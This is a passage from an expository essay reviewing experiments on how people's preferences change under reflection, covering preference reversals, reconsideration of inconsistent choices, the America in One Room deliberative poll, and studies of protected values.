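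Most of the evidence on lasting effects covers a very short time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues noted in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that the known shifts in preference had appeared within seconds of the choice. The second round of faces came later, but in the same experiment. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and others in the Lund group reported that shifts in political attitudes lasted a week, long enough to rule out a passing confusion. The shifts were larger among people who had argued for the altered answer, which suggests that giving reasons, usually part of reflection, can entrench a view the person never held.

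### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the cases so far, context has shifted a preference that already existed. A *preference reversal* raises the possibility that the method of asking determines which option a person prefers. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between a safe bet and a risky one, and separately put a price on each. A typical pair offers a 97% chance of £8 or a 31% chance of £32. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one, while far fewer do the opposite.

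Experimenters usually give the two bets similar expected payoffs, so closeness is an obvious suspect. To see what error alone predicts, let p be the share of people who truly prefer the safe bet, r the chance of choosing the wrong bet, and s the chance of ranking the two prices wrongly. People choose the safe bet and price the risky one higher with probability

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

and do the opposite with probability

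pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

The difference between the two is (2p − 1)(s − r). If people are evenly divided between the bets, the difference is zero, however often they make mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this model and rejected it. In the model, closeness explains why people contradict themselves but not why they do so mostly in one direction.

But pricing errors may be lopsided. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga considers someone who names a random price between zero and the prize. If the safe bet's prize is £8 and the risky bet's is £32, this person will price the risky bet higher 87.5% of the time without preferring it. People don't price bets this randomly, but the example shows that pure noise can produce a one-sided pattern. Braga also tried a model in which people's preferences vary from moment to moment. It could reproduce the usual results,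 but only with assumptions that are hard to justify. Those assumptions also couldn't explain why, in some experiments, reversals became equally common in both directions after repetition and feedback.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani likewise conclude in *Stochastic choice and preference reversals* that some of these anomalies come from real biases while others only appear to. But noise does not seem to explain all preference reversals. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2016) allowed for random variation in a very general way and still found reversals. People were highly regular both when choosing and when pricing, but the two tasks seemed to involve quite different ways of thinking, even when the experimenters made them as similar as they could.

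That regularity makes it hard to sort preferences by their margins. Repeating a question normally helps expose a weak preference, because the answers vary. Here, a person might choose the safe bet nearly every time but price the risky one higher nearly every time. Choosing and pricing would then each indicate a large margin, in opposite directions, and repeating either method would give the same result.

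Even when methods agree on which option people prefer, the size of the preference can depend on what else they have in mind. Johansson and colleagues describe experiments in which people paid to avoid pain. They consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amount they would pay to avoid a given pain varied greatly with the other pains on offer and the money they had in hand. Someone might pay 20p to avoid a pain and 40p to avoid the same pain a few minutes later. The ranking is stable, but a system that measured the size of the preference by payment would record a doubling in the person's dislike of the pain.

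## Choices reconsidered after inconsistencies are pointed out

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" by reversing one of his own preferences between gambles, though he granted that a preference, being subjective, cannot be wrong in the ordinary sense. Experimenters have since put other people in a similar position by showing them that their answers conflict and asking what they want to do about it. This is the closest laboratory experiments come to one person reflecting alone, because participants get no new facts and, unlike people in a group discussion, hear nobody else's reasons.

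### One retirement plan, described twice

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. Each investment determined how much a person with no other money could spend every year from age 65. The students received $40.25 per session whatever they chose. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them returned and repeated the choices, most with different sums.

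In one version, a 35-year-old has put money into risky assets. There is a 50% chance that the investment goes badly, leaving the person with an equal chance of $108,000 or $52,000 a year. If it goes well, a cautious plan locks in $150,000, while a risky plan gives an equal chance of $225,000 or $108,000. One screen showed the two plans as branching trees, and another showed them with the probabilities multiplied out.

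| Yearly spending | Cautious plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | 0% | 25% |
| $150,000 | 50% | 0% |
| $108,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $52,000 | 25% | 25% |

Across all versions of the sums, 25% of the returning students initially chose the cautious plan when they saw the trees and 43% when they saw the totals. The trees and the totals show the same chances of the same amounts, so expected utility theory requires the same choice in both cases.

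Each student made 37 choices, presented in seven different ways, and a computer then searched the answers for conflicts. For each conflict, the student saw both answers and judged whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student who thought the answers should match could choose either plan for both. Students could also keep both answers or reverse both. A student whose choices formed a cycle, as the academic adviser's did, was asked to rank the options but could refuse. Students went through this process twice in each session.

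The students who returned revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs. The computer also showed them consistent pairs as a placebo, and they changed only 1.9% of those. When they saw a cycle, they ranked the options 72.9% of the time. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

A little over a third of the improvement wore off between sessions. Inconsistencies had fallen to 11.0% by the end of the first session but were back up to 15.1% at the start of the second. The remaining improvement also appeared among students who saw new sums, so students can't have kept it simply by remembering their answers. Benjamin and colleagues think the students had learned to take more care.

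A person can remove a conflict between two answers by changing either one, so becoming consistent doesn't show that they have discovered what they prefer. If students had chosen which answer to change arbitrarily, their final answers in the two sessions should have matched no better than their initial ones. Among students who saw the same sums both times, initial answers matched 72.5% of the time and final answers 77.7%. This small gain is some evidence that students were moving towards a lasting preference, though some may only have made their answers consistent for that session.

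Students said that 45.7% of their revisions corrected a mistake, which is consistent with noise in their original choices. They said they made another 38.4% because answering the questions had changed what they wanted. If these explanations are accurate, a large minority of the revisions reflected changed preferences rather than corrected mistakes.

### Less noise around the same average

To separate the two, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which a student takes the safer option whenever

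x + ε ≥ κ.

Here x is the logarithm of the student's aversion to risk, ε is a random error, and κ is the level at which someone would be indifferent between the two options. The estimated variance of the error fell by about 70% over the two sessions, but average risk aversion did not change systematically.

Yet the students chose risky options slightly more often as they reconsidered. In the model, this requires no change of taste, because most of them preferred the riskier option in these gambles and errors had been pulling their choices towards an even split. Someone who favours the risky option by 1σ chooses it 84% of the time. If the error variance falls by 70%, the same margin equals 1.8 of the new, smaller σ, and the person chooses it 97% of the time. Someone looking only at the choices might wrongly conclude that reflection had made people more willing to take risks.

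The 95% confidence interval for the change in typical risk aversion during the first session's reconsideration runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 14%. Between the starts of the two sessions, it runs from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 71%, so a substantial change in either direction remains possible. The students were also unusually tolerant of risk initially, and older people might become more or less cautious after reconsidering.

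The average can also stay steady while individuals move in opposite directions. The model's point estimates imply a correlation of only about 0.6 between people's underlying risk aversion in one session and in the other. Benjamin and colleagues consider these estimates too imprecise to rely on. If the estimates are roughly right, though, reflection removed noise within each session while individual preferences drifted between sessions.

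The model is also limited by its assumption that people's real preferences obey expected utility theory. It therefore counts every violation as an error, even one that a person would defend.

### The principle people kept violating

Students violated one principle, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual choices, about as often at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Suppose a 50-year-old investor must choose between a sure $150,000 a year and an equal chance of $225,000 or $108,000. On one screen, the student plans only for this choice and the matching one after a bad result. On another, the student also decides whether the investor should turn down a guaranteed $100,000 at age 35. Once that offer is gone, it can't affect what the investor may still receive, so the principle requires the same choice on both screens.

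Some people may care about what they gave up, so that someone who has refused a safe $100,000 judges every later result against it. Benjamin and colleagues worked out one model of this, which predicted that people would take more risks after refusing the safe offer. But in the reconsidered choices, about as many people became more cautious as became bolder. Random error would also produce an even split, but then reconsideration should have reduced these violations along with the rest. Students may also have changed their complete plans to match answers on other screens and so created new conflicts here. The result is a reason not to assume that every inconsistency is a mistake, but it is weak evidence for any particular preference.

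### Choosing between a rule and a gamble

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six written rules for choosing between gambles and asked which they wanted to follow. Participants could accept a rule, letting it choose for them, or make the choice themselves. One rule, transitivity, gives you A over C if you choose A over B and B over C. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule. They then chose between real gambles with prizes of up to $30, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

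When participants broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and their gambles side by side. They could change the gambles, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended each way. The rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding and because a few people changed their choices but were still inconsistent.

| Rule | Changed the gambles | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
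|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same question returns | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Changing a part that both gambles share should not change your choice | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble should not change your choice | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Never choose a gamble with worse chances throughout | 29 | 21 | 49 |
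| All six rules | 47 | 13 | 37 |

People who dropped the rule also kept their gambles, so half of the violating choices stayed the same. Keeping a choice doesn't always show conviction. Hardly anybody wants worse chances of winning, and 90% of participants accepted the last of the six rules, which excludes choosing them. Yet people who had broken that rule usually kept their gambles. They may not have understood how the rule applied, and fatigue probably contributed too. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of using the rule, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

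A replication supports only part of the original conclusion. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an unchosen option. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of them, this rule and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even after a prompt.

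Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a modified design. They tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn, showing them on screen which outcomes of two gambles would occur together. In one pair, both gambles have a 20% chance of €30. The better one has a 42% chance of €9 and the worse one a 38% chance, a difference worth 36 cents on average. But there is a 20% chance that the better gamble pays nothing when the worse one pays €30. Someone who fears regretting that outcome might knowingly choose the worse gamble.

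Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as intentional if the person finally declined the rule and still broke it, and as a mistake if the person finally accepted the rule and had changed their gamble choices to follow it. Of the violations that fit either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers counting different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had first accepted the rule. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

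Their broader count has the opposite weakness, because a tired participant who never asked for a rule, broke it and then changed nothing would count as an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues reply that people had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. But in the other 71%, the person had declined the rule from the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to ask for it, so the 70% probably includes some people who didn't object to the rule.

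### Pressure to please the experimenter

People who learn that their answers conflict may revise them because they think they are supposed to. Benjamin and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their method. They used the placebo questions to check whether students changed answers just because someone asked about them, and students almost never did. This check does not rule out the problem, because students whose answers already match have no contradiction to feel embarrassed about.

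Benjamin and colleagues also tried to make inconsistency seem acceptable. Before making their choices, students read about Ian Trantivi, a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling like that. Fewer than 1% of students' explanations for their revisions mentioned what the experimenters wanted, though people may not notice or admit such a motive. Other details pushed students toward consistency. They read on the screen that they had chosen one plan "but" had chosen the other elsewhere, and each plan was labeled with the same letters every time, a hint that the choices should match. Benjamin and colleagues recommend changing the wording and testing other labels in future studies.

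Nielsen and Rehbeck answer the worry differently. Their participants could resolve a conflict between two of their own decisions either way. The experimenters also offered six "control" rules that reversed sensible rules, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 11% of participants accepted each control rule, so people did not simply agree to whatever the experimenters proposed.

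Benjamin and colleagues object that a simple rule is appealing when nothing on the screen reminds people why they might want to break it, and that comparing it with an absurd rule can't correct for this. An online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck gives some support to the broader worry that people revise their choices just to comply. It tested the rule about mixing gambles and its opposite on 500 people. Far more people accepted the sensible rule (75% compared with 25%), but those who had accepted and broken either rule changed their gambles to fit it 31% of the time. Confusion or a habit of complying could therefore explain many of the online revisions.

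When experimenters present reasons on both sides, people defend their violations more often. In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants rated an argument against one of the standard axioms as more compelling than the argument for it. More recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, summarised by Herweg and colleagues, also found that people often kept their original choices after reading such arguments. People's conclusions on reflection depend partly on which considerations the experimenter raises.

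Another approach is to let people revise their choices without telling them that anything is wrong. *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions* (Breig and Feldman, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants made the same 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. On an index where 1 means full consistency with expected utility theory, their average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Some improvement therefore happens even when no one points out an inconsistency. The design also removes most of the motive for the deliberate switching that Agranov and Ortoleva found, because a revised choice replaces the earlier one, so participants can't hedge by combining the two.

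### The missing test of preference margins

The main results from Benjamin and colleagues, Nielsen and Rehbeck, and Herweg and colleagues do not break down revisions by preference margin, so they can't show whether strong preferences survive this kind of reflection better than weak ones.

The nearest substitute is the reasons Cornell students gave. They said some of the options were equally good when explaining 24.9% of the cases they left inconsistent and 9.4% of those they revised. Given the number of cases, this suggests that they revised roughly a quarter of the conflicts they explained by indifference and about half of the others. People who only slightly prefer one option to another may contradict themselves often but see little point in fixing it. A low revision rate would then reflect indifference rather than stability. However, students gave these reasons after deciding, so some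 may have claimed indifference to excuse an inconsistency.

Other evidence also hints that small margins lead to violations. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said the gambles that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to what the rule required. Lucia (2024) found that people who chose quickly and confidently were more likely to obey the rule about mixing gambles. But confidence is an ambiguous measure of the margin, because a person can strongly prefer a risky bet and still doubt that it will win. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people in which low confidence sometimes meant near-indifference and sometimes meant only that people were unsure whether their gamble would pay off.

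A direct test would estimate each person's margins from one set of choices, then let them reconsider a different set. Breig and Feldman's design could be adapted for this, since its repeated choices would measure noise before anyone revised. If reflection only reduces noise, by the 70% estimated at Cornell, people should end up with the option they originally favoured about 68% of the time at a margin of 0.25σ, 97% at 1σ and almost always at 2σ. If they abandoned preferences with 2σ margins more often than this predicts, reflection would be changing the preferences themselves. Another session weeks later would show whether the changes lasted.

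The test would also have to let people reconsider answers that did not conflict, because otherwise it would seldom test a strong preference. If noise were the only cause of conflicts, and an experiment asked equally often about preferences with margins of 0.25σ, 1σ and 2σ, only about 6% of the conflicts would involve the 2σ preferences.

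## A deliberative poll: America in One Room

In a *deliberative poll*, people reconsider their political opinions with new facts and other people's arguments, whereas people in the experiments on inconsistency reconsidered their choices alone. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give them briefing material with the case for and against each proposal. The participants meet for a few days to discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and put questions to panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original survey again in private. They don't vote as a group or try to reach a consensus.

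*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three completed the event. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same survey twice over about the same period, without briefing material or discussion.

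The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats gave the most extreme rating on one side, at least 15% of Republicans gave the most extreme rating on the other, and most members of each party who took a side were on the same side as their party's extreme.

Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. The two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 polarised proposals. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

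### Movement from the ends of the scale

People at the extremes might have been expected to move least, because they had already gone as far as the scale allowed and party loyalty might lead them to dismiss opposing arguments. Fishkin and colleagues also saw a reason to expect the opposite, because these people might never have seriously engaged with the other side. The beliefs about toothbrushing that William McGuire studied were easy to attack for much the same reason.

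At first sight, the results favour the second view. Averaged over the 26 proposals, Democrats who began at their party's end of the scale moved 1.4 points away from it, and Republicans who began at their party's end moved 2.6 points away. Democrats as a whole moved only 0.1 points in the same direction, and Republicans as a whole moved 0.8. If ratings measure margins, the strongest preferences seem to have been the least stable.

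But someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down. The groups that began at the ends of the scale moved inwards on all 26 proposals in both parties, and a few careless answers would have been enough to cause that. Regression to the mean adds to the effect.

The question of repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare, shows how much this could matter. Before the weekend, 48% of Republicans gave repeal a 10 and 58% of Democrats gave it a 0. Those shares and the published averages are enough to estimate how everyone else moved.

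| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who began at 10 | 10.0 | 7.3 | −2.7 |
| All other Republicans | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 |
| Democrats who began at 0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| All other Democrats | 4.5 | 3.3 | −1.1 |

The average for all Democrats barely changed (1.87 before and 1.84 after). Those who started at 0 moved towards the middle while the rest moved towards 0, as they would if much of the movement were noise. Democrats who started at 0 moved about 42% of the way to their party's original average. If Republicans' answers regressed by the same proportion, those who started at 10 would have fallen about 1.0 point further than their party as a whole. They fell 0.9 points further, so regression could explain all the extra movement of the most extreme Republicans on this proposal. The comparison is rough, because the Democrats had also deliberated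 and some of their movement may have been real.

The 1.8-point fall in the average for all Republicans is much harder to dismiss. Fishkin and colleagues grouped respondents by party rather than by their first answer, so errors in both directions should largely cancel out.

A rating of 10 is also an imperfect sign of a strong preference. Fishkin and colleagues note that "strongly" in their article refers to a position on the scale, not to attitude strength. The groups that moved furthest from the ends of the scale were Democrats on the savings bond (5.4 points) and Republicans on rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement (5.0 points). Many participants had probably thought little about either issue. Democrats who gave a 10 to protecting immigrants brought to the country as children, a far more familiar issue, moved only 0.2 points.

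### What a control group can remove

Suppose everyone's real position on a proposal is 8. Because of noise, a quarter of people answer 6, half answer 8 and a quarter answer 10, and each person's second answer is independent of the first. Suppose also that a weekend of discussion lowers every real position by 1 point.

| First answer | Change among deliberators | Change among controls | Difference |
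|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | +1 | +2 | −1 |

Without controls, people at 10 seem to have moved three times as far as people at 8, and people at 6 seem to have become keener on the proposal. Subtracting the change among controls who gave the same first answer recovers the true effect of 1 point in every row. Subtracting the average change in the whole control group would not help, because it is zero. The real study's control group hardly changed overall, but that is not enough to rule out the same distortion there.

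Controls don't solve every problem with the ends of the scale. Imagine 100 people whose real position is 10 and who answer without error. Discussion lowers support by 2 points in half of them and raises it by 2 points in the other half. The scale stops at 10, so the second half can't mark 12, and the recorded average falls to 9 even though average support is unchanged. Controls would stay at 10, so the comparison would show a 1-point fall. Removing this artefact requires a scale with room beyond the strongest answers, or another measure, such as how much people would give up to get the policy.

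Fishkin and colleagues did compare people who began at the ends with the control group. On all 26 proposals, the gap between the most extreme Democrats and the most extreme Republicans narrowed significantly more among participants than in the control group. This is good evidence that something in the weekend moved extreme answers, but it doesn't show that they moved further than moderate ones. To test that, the researchers would also have to subtract the control group's change for people who began at 6, 7 or 8 and then compare the results, and they report no such test.

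The follow-up study comes closer. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into one score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and plotted changes by starting score for participants and controls. In the broad middle of the range, more conservative participants moved left and more liberal ones moved right, while controls changed very little. Averaging 26 answers removes much of the noise, so regression to the mean should be weaker here. But the score measures how consistently someone sides with one camp. A person who gives half the proposals the most liberal rating and half the most conservative scores 5, the same as someone who is neutral on everything.

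Participants who gave more extreme policy answers also warmed more to the other party. Democrats who had given no extreme answers on the polarised proposals warmed to Republicans by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, from 37 to 40. Those who had given 16 or more warmed by 16 points, from 8 to 24. Among Republicans, the changes were 10 and 24 points, although the second figure comes from only ten people. Regression to the mean is less of a worry here because the researchers sorted people by their policy answers and not by the feelings they were measuring. Still, someone who starts at 8 can't drop much further, and people can come to like their opponents without agreeing with them.

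### Weaker support or a change of side

A preference can weaken a great deal without reversing. On a scale where 5 is neutral, someone who moves from 10 to 6 has lost four-fifths of their distance from neutral but still favours the proposal, while someone who moves from 6 to 4 has moved half as far and changed sides.

People who began at their party's end of the scale have 52 averages, one for each party on each of the 26 proposals. Only two of these crossed the midpoint. Democrats who began at 10 on the savings bond moved to an average of 4.6, and Republicans who began at 0 on the trade agreement moved to just over 5. Nine of the 52 averages for whole parties crossed the midpoint, and all nine had started within about 2 points of it. For example, Republicans as a group went from 4.6 to 6.1 on protecting immigrants brought to the country as children, while those who had started at 0 reached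 only 3.7.

So having a strong opinion seems to have done more to keep people on the same side than to keep them in exactly the same position. This is partly arithmetic, as in the random-walk example, but a rule based only on which side people are on could still rely on extreme answers more than a rule based on how much they care.

But averages can conceal reversals by individuals. Republicans who began at 10 on repealing the Affordable Care Act fell to an average of 7.3. They could all have moved to 7 or 8, or up to 44% could have switched sides by dropping to 4 while the rest stayed at 10. The share of all Republicans at 10 fell from 48% to 22%, so more than half of those who began there must have left. For the group to average 7.3, those who left can't have moved more than about 4.9 points on average, which would put them very slightly on the side of repeal. Most of them may have weakened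 their support without reversing it, but only individual answers could confirm that.

### Ten months later

In July 2020, 491 of the participants answered the policy questions again. The table shows their average scores, with higher numbers being more conservative.

| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
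| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About 29% of the change on immigration remained, 16% on foreign policy and 13% on the economy. Nearly all of the small change on health care lasted. About a third of the overall change remained, but even that seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared it with changes in the control group. The overall score understates how much people moved at first, because they moved right on the economy and left on everything else.

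People seem to have changed their minds for a time and then changed back. Most of the change didn't last, so it wasn't drift as defined here, but it wasn't simply noise either, because the averages for whole parties moved far more than the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants went home to their usual friends and media and to a bitter election campaign. They argue that a poll meant to advise a government should record people's views while the arguments are fresh, so it still serves its purpose if those views later revert. By that reasoning, the answers at the end of the weekend are the considered ones, although people held them only briefly.

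The effect on voting seems to have lasted longer. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Part of that gap arose because participants had been slightly more liberal from the start (by about a third of a point on the ten-point score). To allow for such differences, the researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted votes from people's original opinions, party and background. It predicted most participants' votes well, but those with starting scores between 3 and 5 were more likely to back Biden than it predicted.

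This is the clearest sign that the lasting effects depended on where people began, and it fits the hypothesis. Someone with middling policy views may find the choice between candidates close, so a modest influence can decide it. But people in the middle also tended to know less about politics at the start, and Lindell notes that studies of deliberation suggest less knowledgeable people change their opinions more. It is therefore hard to tell whether weak preferences or lack of knowledge explains the result.

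### Conformity and the reply

Discussion may change minds for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) warned that groups tend to go to extremes. He quotes a description of how members become reluctant to mention facts that contradict an emerging consensus, which biases the discussion. People may also adjust their views to match those around them. When everybody moves in one direction after hours of talk, the change can look like the result of reflection even if much of it came from social pressure.

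Fishkin and colleagues reply that they designed the event to prevent this. The briefing material and expert panels gave both sides, and the moderators brought up arguments that a group had missed. Participants recorded their ratings in confidential questionnaires, so nobody had to reveal a final opinion. More than 90% of them strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

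Evidence from other events supports the reply. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They tested whether group members converged, went further in the direction they already leaned, or adopted the views of richer, better-educated or male members. None of these effects was routine or strong.

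In two more recent online polls covering 32 countries, opinions consistently converged in the control groups, but among people who had deliberated they converged on some issues and diverged on others. If discussion mainly produced conformity, the deliberators should have converged more reliably than the control groups. Discussion also changed the order of participants from most to least in favour on nearly every question, which a uniform push towards one side would not do. In a third event, groups shifted towards the positions their members had voiced, and the link was stronger when speakers gave better justifications.

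Even when answers are confidential, a participant who spends three days with the same dozen people may come to share their outlook without feeling any pressure. Fishkin and colleagues report that, in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to cause most of the change, but that finding doesn't show whether people respond to the arguments or to the group. The return to earlier opinions within ten months is consistent with either explanation, since people had left the group and were hearing fewer of the other side's arguments. An experiment could separate the two by giving some people the arguments in writing, without attribution, and others the same arguments in a live discussion group, then comparing how much each set of people changed at every starting position.

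## Values people call absolute, tested with counterexamples

To get round the limits of a rating scale, researchers can ask people what they would accept in return for giving up something they favour. Some people say that nothing would be enough, for example that no economic gain could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used the term "protected values" for values that resist trade-offs, particularly with money. They proposed that such values come from rules about how to act, whatever the consequences.

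Taken literally, a protected value is an infinite preference margin, so no finite amount of noise or drift could reverse the preference. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues say that a person who holds such a value acts as if it had infinite utility. Protected values rule out trade-offs, which the moral convictions that predicted stable attitudes may allow. Hard constraints also rule out trade-offs, so protected values are the most likely candidates for them. Protected values also make people's values hard to combine. If one person would pay an infinite amount of tax to save a forest, the average is infinite whatever everyone else would pay.

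### Asking for exceptions

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) suspected that people make absolute claims without thinking much about the possible benefits of an exception. Someone who says that nothing could justify destroying a rainforest may not have considered a benefit such as a cure for malaria. Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments with 46 to 63 people each, mostly students.

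In the first, an interviewer read out 13 situations to 50 students, who said whether each was never acceptable or would be acceptable for a great enough benefit. They answered "never acceptable" 57% of the time, from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins to 90% for a company dumping trash in a river. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these acts acceptable. Students could think of one for 53% of their protected values, but they gave up only 10% of them.

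Students tended to find fewer exceptions for the acts that more of them ruled out (a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 situations). This is only weak evidence that stronger preferences survive reflection better, because if an act has an obvious justification, fewer people will call it unacceptable, and those who do will find a counterexample more easily.

The second experiment gave 50 people more answers to choose from, including qualified ones. They chose "I cannot imagine any situations in which this is acceptable" in 38% of cases. In 28%, they said that the act was unacceptable as a general rule but that we should make exceptions if we are sure enough. Offering only two options may therefore have inflated the number of absolute answers in the first experiment, although the participants and some of the situations were different.

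The third experiment combined the qualified answers with a challenge. People thought of a counterexample for 34% of their protected values. They gave up 40% of the values with a counterexample, compared with 5% of the rest. Yet the overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, because people also began to protect other values. These figures imply that people gave up roughly one in six protected values and began to protect roughly one in six unprotected ones. Baron and Leshner had challenged only values that people already protected, so noise alone would have made some of those disappear.

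Their fourth experiment avoids this problem. Some of the 63 participants looked for counterexamples to every item on a list, whether or not they had protected it, while others did not look for any. In the groups that looked for counterexamples to half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed about the same on the others (46% before and 47% after), so the change did not carry over to other values.

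In the fifth, 52 people imagined that they were the US president and had to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. When they had called both values absolute, they still thought it acceptable to sacrifice either one 66% of the time. They were also more likely than with ordinary values to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% compared with 12%). Some people may find it easy to call several values absolute because they don't expect them to conflict.

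All of this happened in a single sitting, and the fourth experiment's instructions hinted that people could find exceptions if they tried. Nobody knows whether people had gone back to their abandoned claims a week later, as they did with many of their opinions after the deliberative poll.

### Small harms and small risks

If losing a species is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of losing one is infinitely bad too. For the sixth experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from one stomach ache per million people to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected if the person said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. (People said this 11% of the time about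 the stomach ache.)

The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. The last column gives the difference between each pair of shares after converting them to margins.

| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value | Difference in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% | 1.2σ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% | 1.2σ |
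| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% | 1.3σ |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% | 1.0σ |

People with protected values responded to risk much as everyone else did, but from a more cautious starting point. The difference between the groups stays close to 1.2σ, so the protected value looks like a finite extra margin. If it were infinite, their approval would have been zero in every row. These are group averages, however, and some individuals may have refused every time.

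People may treat one chance in ten million as zero, in which case they could approve the wheat and still regard the value as absolute. The seventh experiment tested this by also varying the size of the harm, from one occurrence to 125. Participants considered ten kinds of harm, such as the painful death of a dolphin in a tuna net. The size of the harm affected their answers about both protected and ordinary values, and Baron and Leshner detected no difference between the two effects. Even when participants had said they would allow a harm only if it had no chance of happening, they accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time.

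### Offers that increase opposition

The participants had little personal connection to the wheat or the dolphins. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about a dispute that dominated their lives. All of them opposed the compromises in question. Those who also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify such a compromise, the "moral absolutists", made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

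Each person read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. A second version added a payment from the United States to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In a third, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

When the deal included a material benefit such as money, settlers and students who were not absolutists were less angry and less supportive of violence against it, while absolutists were angrier and more supportive of violence. In another experiment, absolutist settlers also reacted worse when the deal promised Israelis a life free of war and terrorism.

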